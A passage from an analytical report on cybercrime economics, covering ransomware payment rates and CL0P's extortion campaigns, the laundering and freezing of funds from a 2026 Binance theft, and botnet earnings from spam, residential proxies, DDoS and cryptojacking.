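Coveware's cases provide more recent evidence. The table uses its quarterly reports, including *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The mid-2025 payment amounts are from ITPro's *Average ransom payment doubles in a single quarter* and TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*.

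| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $1.13 million | $400,000 | 26% |
| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 | 23% |
| Q4 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 | 20% |
| Q1 2026 | about $680,000 | about $300,000 | 23% |
| Q2 2026 | $1.88 million | $150,000 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $1.03 million | $400,000 | just over 20% |

The payment rate is fairly steady, but the amounts vary so much that it is hard to infer a trend from any single quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, the median halved while the average almost tripled, mainly because of a handful of very large payments. These stemmed largely from the Silent Ransom group's theft of confidential records from law firms.

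GuidePoint Security, which also negotiates for victims, has an even smaller sample. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026. About six of those clients (just under 21%) paid, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 38%. A year earlier, half of 18 clients paid. GuidePoint says that its cases tend to be severe and that many of its clients have insurance.

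Sophos's rate of 48% covers only victims whose data the criminals encrypted, which makes it look much higher than the others. The criminals encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the survey, and in most of the rest the defenders stopped them first. Of all the organisations attacked, about 27% paid to recover encrypted data, which is close to Chainalysis's figure.

Medians also differ because Sophos surveyed only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, whereas Coveware's cases include smaller companies and Chainalysis's data includes strains that collect very small ransoms.

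The long-run trend in the share of victims who pay is unclear because the sources disagree. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports a fall from 85% in 2019 to about 23%. But in Sophos' annual surveys, the share of victims with encrypted data who paid rose from 26% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, before falling to 48%. In the Dutch cases from 2019 to 2022, only about a quarter of victims paid. The decline of the last two years is better supported, since it appears in data from Coveware, GuidePoint, Sophos and Chainalysis.

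### The CL0P campaigns

The most useful evidence on why victims refuse comes from CL0P, a group that has repeated nearly the same attack since 2021. It buys a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) for a product that many organisations use to transfer or store files. It copies data from as many of those organisations as possible before anyone notices, without encrypting anything, and then demands money from each. Coveware has estimated how many victims paid in the first three campaigns and described the next two.

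| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | hundreds | among the lowest; no figure |

The exploit for the Accellion campaign reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks CL0P probably earned tens of millions from the campaign. Even if 25 victims paid a total of only $10 million, the average payment would have been $400,000, which could have roughly covered the exploit. A campaign like this can therefore be worth trying even if almost every victim refuses to pay.

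CL0P may have earned more from MOVEit than from its earlier Accellion or GoAnywhere campaigns, because it reached so many more organisations. Coveware estimates that 2.5% of MOVEit victims paid, which implies 50 to 75 payers, compared with about 25 for Accellion and 20 to 30 for GoAnywhere. These estimates suggest an exception to Coveware's view that the economics weakened with each campaign. Coveware recorded no payments from the Cleo campaign.

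The series resembles a natural experiment because the attacker and the method stayed the same. Better backups can't explain the fall, since the victims never lost their files. But other conditions did change. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had copied, and the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive.

Neither explanation fits the Oracle case. Those victims generally couldn't tell what CL0P had taken, and the data was often sensitive. In 2021 that would have made them likely to pay, but few even replied. This is good evidence that victims had become less willing to pay, although Coveware saw only its own clients, whom it advises to start by assuming they won't pay.

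CL0P tried again in 2026 with Windchill, software that manufacturers use to manage product designs. Hinton reports that CL0P had named about 71 victims by late September, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments by then.

### What has reduced the yield?

Backups help victims avoid paying when criminals encrypt their files. Dutch victims with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay, according to the University of Twente. But backups explain less of the recent change in how many victims pay. In Sophos' surveys, the share of victims with encrypted data who used backups to recover rose from 54% to 66% in a year, while the share who paid fell by only one percentage point.

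For data theft, distrust is a better explanation. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Icarus reportedly received a ransom to delete them, but another criminal group had samples and the victims' names. Later that year, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom group identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret.

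These cases can't have started the decline, because CL0P's payment rate had already collapsed by mid-2023. Coveware gives other reasons that would apply even if criminals kept their word. A victim who pays for silence may still have to notify regulators and customers, and can still face lawsuits, so the silence was worth less than many victims had supposed.

Criminals have a better record of handing over decryption keys than of deleting stolen data. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three never received a key and eight received one that at first worked only partly or not at all. At least nine faced further demands, including one that paid €10,000 and was then asked for about €1.3 million, but none of those demands concerned undeleted data. The better record with keys may be one reason Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption, although its own figures don't always support that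 choice. In the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of its clients facing only data theft paid, compared with 20% of all its clients.

Sanctions probably deter some ransom payments, because paying a sanctioned person or group can be illegal. Chainalysis gives increased regulatory scrutiny as one reason for fewer payments, and Meurs and colleagues mention sanctions among the risks that victims weigh, but neither measures the effect.

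A shift to smaller targets could also produce more attacks without more revenue. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were concentrating on small and medium-sized companies because they believed these companies pay faster. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes Akira doing this successfully, with low demands and an above-average payment rate. GuidePoint expects AI agents to increase such attacks by reducing the effort involved, which used to deter attackers from targeting small organisations.

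But a shift to smaller victims doesn't fit the payment data very well. It should have lowered the median payment, which rose almost fivefold in 2025 in Chainalysis's data. The Record attributes that rise to gangs focusing on larger victims, the opposite of Camichel's account. The median victim size in Coveware's data also rose, from 200 employees in late 2025 to 750 in the second quarter of 2026.

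The remaining explanation is that there are too many attackers. GuidePoint Security's *2025 Shattered Records* counts 124 named groups in 2025, more than in any previous year. In the third quarter of 2026 there were 112 active groups, up from 76 a year earlier. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases that quarter, whereas Akira had 14% at the end of 2025.

If only a limited number of organisations are willing to pay, additional groups mostly divide the same money. They may also make victims less willing to pay. Coveware reports that criminals often steal the same company's data more than once in a year, and a company that has been through one extortion attempt has a better idea of what paying can achieve. New groups also have no record of keeping their promises. A group that breaks its promises keeps all of the extra money, but the loss of trust hurts every other group.

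Crowding among ransomware groups could explain why attacks have risen while revenue has stayed flat, but so could growing resistance among victims, and the available data can't separate the two. The crowding may also be partly a result of police action against large groups, whose members scattered into smaller ones. The total that victims will pay isn't fixed either, since ransomware groups collected about 50% more in 2023 than in 2025.

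### Do the remaining payers pay more?

Criminals may be making up for refusals to pay by collecting larger payments, but the evidence is mixed. The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, and GuidePoint's average rose by 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $321,000. However, Sophos's median fell from $1 million to $769,000 in its latest survey, and Coveware's was $400,000 in both the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

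The median ransom payment can rise without any victim paying more. Suppose five victims pay $10,000, $10,000, $10,000, $60,000 and $300,000. The median is $10,000 and the total is $390,000. If the three smallest payers refuse to pay, the median rises to $180,000, but the total falls by 8%.

In GuidePoint's cases, larger payments did not make up for more frequent refusals. In 2025, 18 negotiations led to nine payments averaging $240,000, for a total of about $2.2 million, or $120,000 per negotiation. In 2026, 29 negotiations led to six payments averaging $321,000, for a total of about $1.9 million, or about $66,000 per negotiation.

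Criminals who steal the right data can still earn far more than that. Payments that investigators have traced to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data without encrypting it, average about $600,000 per victim in 2026. GuidePoint attributes the contrast with CL0P's Windchill campaign to what the groups stole. CL0P took mostly engineering files and product specifications, which put less regulatory pressure on a company to pay than its customers' personal data would.

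## How much of a cryptocurrency theft can the thief spend?

Unlike a ransomware group, a thief who steals cryptocurrency directly doesn't need the victim to agree to pay. The thief also doesn't need a bank to let a transfer stand. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. Martin (2026) reports in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that the coins left in about 20 minutes.

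Binance initially found that the attacker may have got in through an engineer's laptop and used that access to submit unauthorised withdrawals. It found no evidence that private keys had leaked. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) points to a compromise of the system that signs withdrawals from Binance's hot wallets, the wallets an exchange keeps online to serve its customers. Both accounts could be true, because an intruder who can get a system to sign a withdrawal doesn't need to copy the key. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* adds that the preparation took months and allegedly began with a fake job interview for an employee.

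The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement.

In the Bangladesh Bank theft, 89% of the money the hackers tried to transfer never left the account. At Binance, hackers moved billions of dollars to their own addresses before anyone stopped them. What they could do with it then depended largely on which coins they had taken.

### Who can freeze a stolen coin?

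Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them because they control the software that records who holds the tokens. In *It's always North Korea*, White (2026) explains that an issuer can blacklist an address so that the tokens there can't be moved. Sometimes the issuer can also destroy them and create replacements for the victim.

No company issues bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so no company can cancel the coins or issue new ones. The computers that run each network accept any transfer signed with the right key. An exchange can still freeze stolen bitcoin if the thief deposits it there.

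Some services fall between the two. For example, the operators of a bridge, which moves value from one blockchain to another, might pause transfers. But as White points out, the coins then usually stay in a wallet only the thief can open, so neither the thief nor the victim can use them. Binance could therefore lose more than North Korea gains.

Similarly, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved about $32 million from an address linked to the attack into a protected wallet, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The thieves can no longer reach the money, but Binance can't have it until the network's governing body decides to release it.

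Even an issuer has to act before the thief swaps the stablecoins for something else. Tether, which issues USDT, froze stolen tokens on Ethereum 37 minutes after they arrived. Circle, which issues USDC, blocked $823 million before the thieves had converted any of it. A faster thief might have kept some of that money, but selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of tokens at once lowers the price the thief gets for them.

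### Frozen, seized and returned

Published figures for the theft differ slightly. Binance puts it at $6.34 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion and Elliptic, another blockchain-tracing firm, at $6.43 billion. Radar Digital attributes the gap to different ways of valuing the coins. TechRadar's figure of $6.7 billion is an outlier.

The figures for what the thieves lost are harder to compare, because they mix coins that nobody can move, coins that a court has put under government control and coins that Binance has recovered. In the first of two US government updates in November, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. TechRadar quotes the department's explanation that this was part of a frozen sum of more than $2.7 billion.

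The second update, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), describes a forfeiture action, which is a lawsuit to take legal ownership of criminal proceeds. The lawsuit covered more than $1.1 billion that the government had already restrained, so this was not new money either.

On 2 December, Binance announced it had received about $27.8 million in USD1, a stablecoin issued by BitGo. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) calls this the first recovery of stolen assets. BitGo could transfer the frozen tokens without the key holder's consent.

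| Date (2026) | Source of figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Binance | about $3 billion | Frozen, early count |
| 30 October | White | about $2.4 billion, plus about $600 million | Frozen stablecoins, plus other frozen assets |
| 12 November | Justice Department | over $2.7 billion | Frozen, including over $1.2 billion under court authority |
| 20 November | Elliptic | $2.85 billion | Frozen or seized |
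| 23 November | Justice Department | over $2.9 billion | Frozen, seized or returned with US help |
| 2 December | Binance | $28 million | Returned |

The first five rows describe largely the same money. About 45% of the haul was out of the thieves' reach by late November, but Binance had announced the return of less than 0.5% by early December. The returned share should rise a good deal, because White expects Binance to recover almost all of the $2.4 billion in stablecoins.

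In *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, Varghese reports on an order that covers more than the whole theft. The $6.5 billion is the legal scope of the order, and nobody has located or returned that much. A court order can't stop a bitcoin transfer, but it can make exchanges and brokers in the court's jurisdiction wary of accepting the coins, which leaves the thieves with fewer buyers.

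The headline of Cabral (2026), *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, seems to refer to customers' balances, which Binance had refilled by 13 November from its own money and its insurance funds. Its customers are in much the same position as bank customers after a refund.

### What the thieves did with the rest

Elliptic's figures for 20 November give a rough breakdown of all the stolen funds. The last row is Elliptic's total minus the first two rows, so it may partly reflect changes in coin prices.

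| Position on 20 November | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still at addresses associated with the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Elsewhere | about $1.2 billion | 19% |

The thieves had not moved any of the 18,270 bitcoin they had withdrawn directly from Binance, worth about $1.2 billion at the price Elliptic used. Between 17 and 20 November they emptied five of their nine largest ether wallets, which held about $860 million, but they sent most of that to new addresses and swapped only about $70 million for bitcoin.

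They made the swaps on THORChain, a service for exchanging coins on one blockchain for coins on another. THORChain describes itself as decentralised and promises on its website not to censor transactions or check identities. On 31 October the FBI published the attacker's addresses and asked services, including the network of computers that controls THORChain, to block them.

Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain by late November, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story. Elliptic warned that the figure could count some money more than once. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford argued that criminals would exchange their coins elsewhere if the service shut down.

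A swap changes which cryptocurrency the thief holds, but tracing firms can often follow the money from one blockchain to the other. To hide the trail, the launderers put some of the bitcoin through coinjoins. In a coinjoin, several people combine their coins in one transaction and each takes out the same value they put in, so an observer can't easily tell which coins came from whom. Elliptic had traced $149 million of the stolen funds to coinjoins by 20 November and $342 million a week later. Some of this money had already been through THORChain, so adding the THORChain and coinjoin totals would count it twice.

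A coinjoin hides a thief's coins among other people's, so it works less well as the thief's share of the pool grows. If a thief supplies $90 million of a $100 million pool, an observer can guess that any coin leaving the pool is stolen and be right nine times out of ten. A multi-billion-dollar theft is therefore harder to hide than a small one with the same tools.

The hackers emptied the wallets in 20 minutes, but it took the launderers four weeks to move roughly a tenth of the haul through THORChain. At that average rate, swapping the remaining unfrozen coins would take more than four months, although the launderers were speeding up in late November. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters the laundering could take months or even years.

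### From bitcoin to ordinary money

After all this the thief still has bitcoin, which few suppliers of food, fuel or machinery accept, so someone has to exchange it for dollars or yuan. A large exchange could do it but would check the seller's identity and might freeze the coins, so Elliptic expects the launderers to need a service such as an over-the-counter broker. These brokers buy and sell large amounts outside an exchange's public market. Many are legitimate, but some don't ask where the coins came from.

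The broker does much the same job as the bank thief's mule. White also lists money mules, exchanges with weak identity checks, Chinese-language platforms, and banks in less regulated places among North Korea's routes to cash. Some deals go through criminal escrow services, which hold one side's payment until the other side has delivered, evidently because thieves and launderers don't trust each other much and can't settle disputes in court.

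North Korea can sometimes skip the broker. White cites a 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of countries that tracks violations of UN sanctions on North Korea. The report found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. A government that buys in bulk from sellers who already avoid banks can trade this way more easily than someone who needs to pay rent. But North Korea then has to hold stablecoins again, at least briefly, and the issuer can freeze them if it recognises them.

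By 20 November, Elliptic had seen few signs that anyone had turned the Binance money into usable cash, so the share the thieves were known to have spent was close to zero. The share they can eventually spend is still unsettled, but it can't exceed about 55% unless they regain frozen coins.

### Why did Bybit's thieves keep so much more?

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. In early March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that only about 3% of the funds had been frozen. The thieves had already converted about 83% into bitcoin, much of it through THORChain.

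Stablecoins account for most of the gap between 45% and 3%. Almost all of the Bybit haul was ether or tokens that represent ether, while the Binance haul included at least $2.4 billion in stablecoins. Without them, the Binance theft comes to about $3.9 billion, of which companies and governments had frozen $450 million to $600 million, or 11% to 15%.

The remaining gap may come from a faster response or from the variety of coins taken in the Binance theft, some of which were on networks with emergency powers like Arbitrum's. The split between stablecoins and other assets dates from the day after the theft, so these percentages are rough.

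Despite the high freezing rate, the Binance thieves controlled about $3.5 billion, compared with less than $1.5 billion for the Bybit thieves. The 45% rate isn't a reliable guide to the next theft, because thieves who can choose what to withdraw may take only bitcoin and ether. However, they can steal only what an exchange holds, and exchanges hold a lot of stablecoins because customers want them.

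By late April 2025, Zhou's figure for the frozen share of Bybit's stolen funds had risen only to about 4%, while the share that investigators could no longer trace had grown from about 20% to 28%. White observes that most of what North Korea steals is never recovered unless somebody freezes it right after the attack.

Some unrecovered money may never have been spent, because coins count as unrecovered even if they sit untouched for years or are locked where nobody can use them.

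### What laundering costs

TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees from the Binance money. On $600 million, that is less than 0.2%, or about $1,700 per million dollars. Even if every dollar had gone through twice, the fee would be only about a third of 1%. Swapping coins is therefore cheap, even for heavily pursued thieves. They lose more to the broker's discount, seizure and delay.

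The freezes have cost the thieves far more than anything else so far. They put $2.85 billion out of the thieves' control, 2,850 times THORChain's estimated fees.

Less is known about the discount, because brokers rarely disclose what they pay for stolen coins. In the earlier examples, the remittance company in the Bangladesh Bank theft admitted to earning about 0.25%, while Florêncio and Herley's mule kept 10%. At those rates, the discount on the $3.5 billion that the Binance thieves still control would be about $9 million or $350 million. The true discount could be higher, because neither intermediary was handling coins that the FBI had publicly listed as stolen.

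The risk of a freeze also affects the discount. Suppose a broker thinks there is a probability *q* that somebody will freeze the coins before he can resell them. Ignoring his other costs, the most he can offer without expecting a loss is

**price = (1 − q) × market value**

If *q* is 15%, a broker will pay at most $850,000 for $1 million in bitcoin. If a coinjoin reduces *q* to 5%, he can pay $950,000. Hiding the trail would then be worth up to $100,000 per million to the thief, about sixty times the cost of the swap. Thieves lose any coins that are frozen, and if the freeze makes brokers more cautious, they also get a lower price for the rest. The FBI's list of addresses and the Abu Dhabi order may reduce thieves' income by lowering that price, even if they don't stop any transfers.

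Delay matters partly because bitcoin's price can change while the thief waits. A 10% rise or fall would change the value of the 18,270 untouched coins by roughly $120 million.

Brokers and launderers also have limited capacity. Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language money laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or about $44 million a day. The thieves' remaining $3.5 billion equals about eleven weeks of their volume at that rate. The networks could launder that much eventually, but probably not quickly unless they turned away other customers, who include scammers and drug traffickers. To move the money faster, the thieves would have to offer the networks a bigger discount.

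So the limit on cash-out, K in the earlier accounting, seems to be a rate. Launderers can process only so much per month at a tolerable price, and a thief who can wait will eventually get much more out of the same haul.

### Could other thieves do as well?

Most of the evidence on very large thefts concerns one unusual thief, North Korea. Chainalysis attributed at least $6.75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to the country by the end of 2025, including about $2 billion that year, and the Binance theft nearly doubled the total. According to White, TRM Labs blames North Korea for 76% of all losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026.

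North Korea's hackers work for a government that won't arrest them, and they can leave stolen coins untouched for years. They also bring launderers new business after each theft, which gives both sides a reason to deal honestly with each other. The theft can be worthwhile even if they cash out only a small share. Redbord told Reuters, "They don't have to get a lot off." The Binance haul was worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, so cashing out even 10% of it would bring in well over 1% of that output.

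In August 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein, who lived in the United States, within reach of its police, stole 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, then worth about $71 million. Over the next five years, he and his wife, Heather Morgan, used false identities and many small transactions to move about 25,000 of them, or 21%, out of the wallet where he had first put them. In early 2022, US agents decrypted a file in his online storage account and found the keys to the wallet. They seized the remaining 94,000 or so bitcoin, by then worth about $3.6 billion, and arrested the couple. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

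Lichtenstein's realised share was therefore at most 21% of the coins, and actually less because investigators later seized some of what he had moved. Waiting multiplied the value of each coin more than sixtyfold, but it also gave investigators years to link the wallet to someone they could arrest. North Korea's hackers also risk a change in prices while they wait, but they face little risk of arrest.

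One case can't show what usually happens to independent thieves. It probably overstates their difficulties, because thieves who get away with it don't appear in court records. Launderers also sell their services to anyone who can pay. An independent thief may get a better price than North Korea for the same coins, because a broker who buys from North Korea risks breaking sanctions and attracting the FBI's attention.

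Smaller thefts are probably easier to convert as well. The Justice Department says that another North Korean scheme, FaceStealer, took more than $400 million in 18 months by luring people in the cryptocurrency industry into fake video calls. The department says the scheme was enabled by AI, which the US administration calls "Super Intelligence". FaceStealer brought in about $22 million a month, roughly half of what the Chinese-language networks handle in a day. A thief stealing at that pace is much less likely to run out of launderers than one who takes $6.3 billion in 20 minutes, and each theft is less likely to trigger an emergency response from every stablecoin issuer at once.

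## What can hijacked computers earn or compute?

A botnet operator can use machines immediately after hijacking them. But many of them are cheap household devices, such as routers and TV boxes, with slow processors and little memory. Their internet connection is often the most valuable thing about them.

Every internet connection has a network address, the number that identifies it to websites. Websites often accept traffic from home addresses and block traffic from data centres, so criminals pay to use home addresses. They also pay for bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, or flooding, many connections together send a website more traffic than it can handle, which knocks it offline.

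### What one botnet earned from spam

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is one of the few direct measurements of a botnet's sales. It studied Storm, a botnet that sent junk email. Storm's operators passed instructions to the sending machines through other hijacked machines. The researchers joined the botnet by running eight go-betweens of their own, and changed the links in some of the outgoing emails so that anyone who clicked arrived at a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no money but recorded who tried to buy something.

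Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send nearly 350 million of these emails. Only 28 people tried to buy, or one for every 12 million emails, and their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

The researchers estimated that their go-betweens had handled about 1.5% of the botnet. On that basis, the whole of Storm would have sold about $7,000 worth of medicine a day, or about $3.5 million a year if it had sent pharmacy spam without a break. Kanich and colleagues warned against relying on a sample of only 28 purchases. Chance alone could put the true annual figure between about $2.3 million and $5 million. Storm's operators would probably have kept about half of the sales revenue as commission.

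At the going rate of a little under $80 per million, hiring someone else to send the 350 million pharmacy emails would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the sales they generated. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were sending the emails on their own behalf, and that their main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers. If so, the botnet could make money for its operators even though renting it at the going rate would have lost money.

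Sending spam also got machines blacklisted. Of the 40,864 sending machines the researchers checked, 81% appeared on a blacklist that many email providers used. Machines that were added to the list after receiving their orders were typically added within an hour and a half. Storm needed a constant supply of new machines, and the researchers estimated that its recruitment emails could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day.

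### Renting out home addresses

The operators of several of the largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 have rented out the IP addresses of infected devices. A residential proxy service relays a customer's traffic through a device in someone's home, so the traffic reaches websites from the home's address instead of the customer's. Some device owners agree to this, but many don't know it is happening.

Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* describes Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Its operators offered bandwidth either without limit for $1,400 a month or by the gigabyte, at a price Synthient gives as "0.20 cents". This is probably a mistake for 20 cents, since TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* reports that Maskify, another seller of Kimwolf's addresses, charged 30 cents per gigabyte. At 20 cents, the unlimited plan would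 be cheaper for anyone using more than 7,000 gigabytes a month.

Maskify advertised more than six million IP addresses, three times Synthient's minimum count of devices. Both numbers could be right, because home IP addresses change. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week from roughly two million devices, so counting addresses can make a botnet look several times bigger than it is.

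Nobody has published Kimwolf's income, but two other services give some idea of what an address earns. SocksEscort sold access to hijacked routers. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, says the service had compromised 369,000 devices and had about 124,000 users, who paid an estimated €5 million or more. That is about €40 per user and €14 per device. The IRS, the US tax agency, also investigated the case. Its *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware and defrauded thousands* (2026) explains that the 369,000 were addresses offered since 2020. In February 2026 SocksEscort had only about 8,000 routers for sale, about 2% of that total.

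The other service, NetNut, belonged to Alarum Technologies, which published its accounts. Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), reports that three security firms linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, shortly before the FBI seized hundreds of the service's domains. Alarum Technologies (2026) had revenue of $40.7 million and a net profit of $1.0 million in 2025. Even if all of that revenue had come from Popa, each device would have brought in at most about $20 in revenue and 50 cents in profit that year.

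These sums are small compared with what some of the customers stole. According to the IRS, people using SocksEscort took $1 million in cryptocurrency from one New Yorker and $700,000 from a Pennsylvania manufacturer. Together, the two thefts equal more than a quarter of what the service is known to have collected from all its customers in over five years. A home internet address is cheap to rent because it is only one of the things a fraud requires, and several services compete to supply it.

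Demand also limits what a botnet can earn from bandwidth. If each of Kimwolf's two million devices relayed 10 gigabytes a month at 20 cents per gigabyte, the operators would take in $4 million a month. But they would have to find customers for 20 million gigabytes a month, and selling that much would push the price down.

Plenty of demand comes from outside the criminal world, though. Alarum Technologies attributed its 28% growth in 2025 to demand from AI, which uses large amounts of data copied from websites. NetNut also had many criminal and espionage customers. In one week in June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using addresses it suspected were NetNut's.

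### Renting out the ability to flood

Kimwolf's operators also sold DDoS attacks. Synthient reports a peak of 29.7 terabits per second, about what three million homes could send at 10 megabits per second each. Cloud servers have much faster connections, and one sending 10 gigabits per second sends as much as a thousand such homes. This helps explain why *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) links the growing intensity of attacks partly to hijacked cloud servers.

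In March 2026, police in three countries dismantled the systems behind Kimwolf and three other botnets, which KrebsOnSecurity says had together infected more than three million devices. Flooding attacks continued, and Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from them, stopped more than 8,200 an hour in the third quarter of the year. It also found that attackers were moving to shorter, more frequent attacks. Attack counts are a poor guide to income, because one customer may order hundreds of attacks and some attackers use their own botnets without charging anyone.

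A botnet operator can earn from the same device in several ways. Kimwolf's operators also installed another company's bandwidth-selling software on hijacked devices, apparently for a fee per installation. But one use can interfere with another. If a device has just taken part in a flood attack, its address may be blacklisted, which makes it less attractive to a customer who wants to pass as an ordinary household.

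### Mining on other people's electricity

Cryptojacking uses a hijacked computer's processor instead of its internet connection. Some cryptocurrencies reward miners with new coins for solving numerical puzzles that keep the blockchain secure. Anyone can mine, but an honest miner has to buy hardware and pay for electricity. A cryptojacker collects the coins while the victim bears those costs.

Criminals mostly use hijacked computers to mine Monero. Its mining algorithm runs well on ordinary processors, whereas specialised machines have made ordinary computers useless for mining bitcoin. Monero also hides who pays whom, so the thief avoids much of the tracing that makes stolen bitcoin hard to spend.

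Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used mining pools' payment records to estimate what cryptojackers earned. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards, and many pools publish what they pay to each wallet. The researchers examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million involved in mining. They extracted wallet addresses from the malware, grouped samples that shared wallets or infrastructure into campaigns, and looked up the payments.

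They found that criminals had mined at least 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million.

| Campaigns | Monero mined | Estimated value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 163,756 | $20 million | 34% |
| The ten largest, including that one | 441,305 | $38 million | 66% |
| The other 2,225 | 299,622 | $20 million | 34% |
| All 2,235 | 740,927 | $58 million | 100% |

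Outside the top ten, the average campaign earned about $9,000 in total. Even that overstates what a typical campaign earned, since about 90% of all the campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins. Mining software cost an average of $35 on underground forums, so many people could try it. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that some of the top earners were unusually good at staying undetected. Mining pools sometimes banned accounts that looked like botnets, which made large campaigns harder to run.

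The dollar figures are rougher than the coin counts because the researchers valued coins at the price on the day the pool paid them out and couldn't see when the criminals sold them. One campaign mined 32,886 coins worth $53,000 at the time, while another mined 23,300 worth $2 million. The total also leaves out mining inside web browsers and at least one popular pool that published no payments.

The study is seven years old, but Monero's rules limit what cryptojackers can earn from it today. The network now creates 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or about 158,000 a year, however many machines are mining. At an assumed price of $400 per coin, all Monero miners, honest and criminal, would receive about $63 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what ransomware groups collected in 2025. If criminals still had a 4.37% share, they would get about $2.8 million a year.

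When more machines join, the puzzles get harder and each machine's share shrinks. Suppose cryptojackers supply 5% of the network's computing power and then double the number of machines they control. Their share rises to about 9.5%, at the expense of other miners. The more machines they already control, the less each new one adds. Cryptojackers can mine other coins, but the same problem applies to any coin with a fixed rate of reward.

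### What the victim pays for each dollar mined

When a hijacked machine is in the cloud, the provider bills the victim for its use. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that victims were billed $53 for every dollar that cryptojackers made. The estimate came from one campaign by a group called TeamTNT. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports that the group mined $8,100 in cryptocurrency and ran up more than $430,000 in cloud costs.

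Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* points out that Sysdig found the money in ten wallets and may have missed others. Finding more wallets might not change the ratio much, because the $430,000 cost to victims looks like a calculation from the number of coins. According to Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking*, Sysdig calculated that mining one Monero coin on a rented Amazon server cost the victim about $11,000, and the wallets held about 40 coins. More coins would have raised both the thieves' earnings and the victims' estimated costs.

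The ratio depends on the type of server and on Monero's price, which was a little over $200 in Sysdig's calculation. At $400, the thief would earn about twice as much from the same $11,000 bill, and the ratio would fall to about 27 to 1. The ratio doesn't apply to home computers, whose owners pay only for extra electricity and wear.

Sysdig estimated that mining earned about 2% of what the stolen machine time was billed at, close to the three cents per dollar that sellers asked for stolen bank credentials. The thief doesn't directly pay for the waste, but it makes the theft conspicuous, because a cryptojacker has to run up $530,000 in other people's bills to make $10,000 at that rate.

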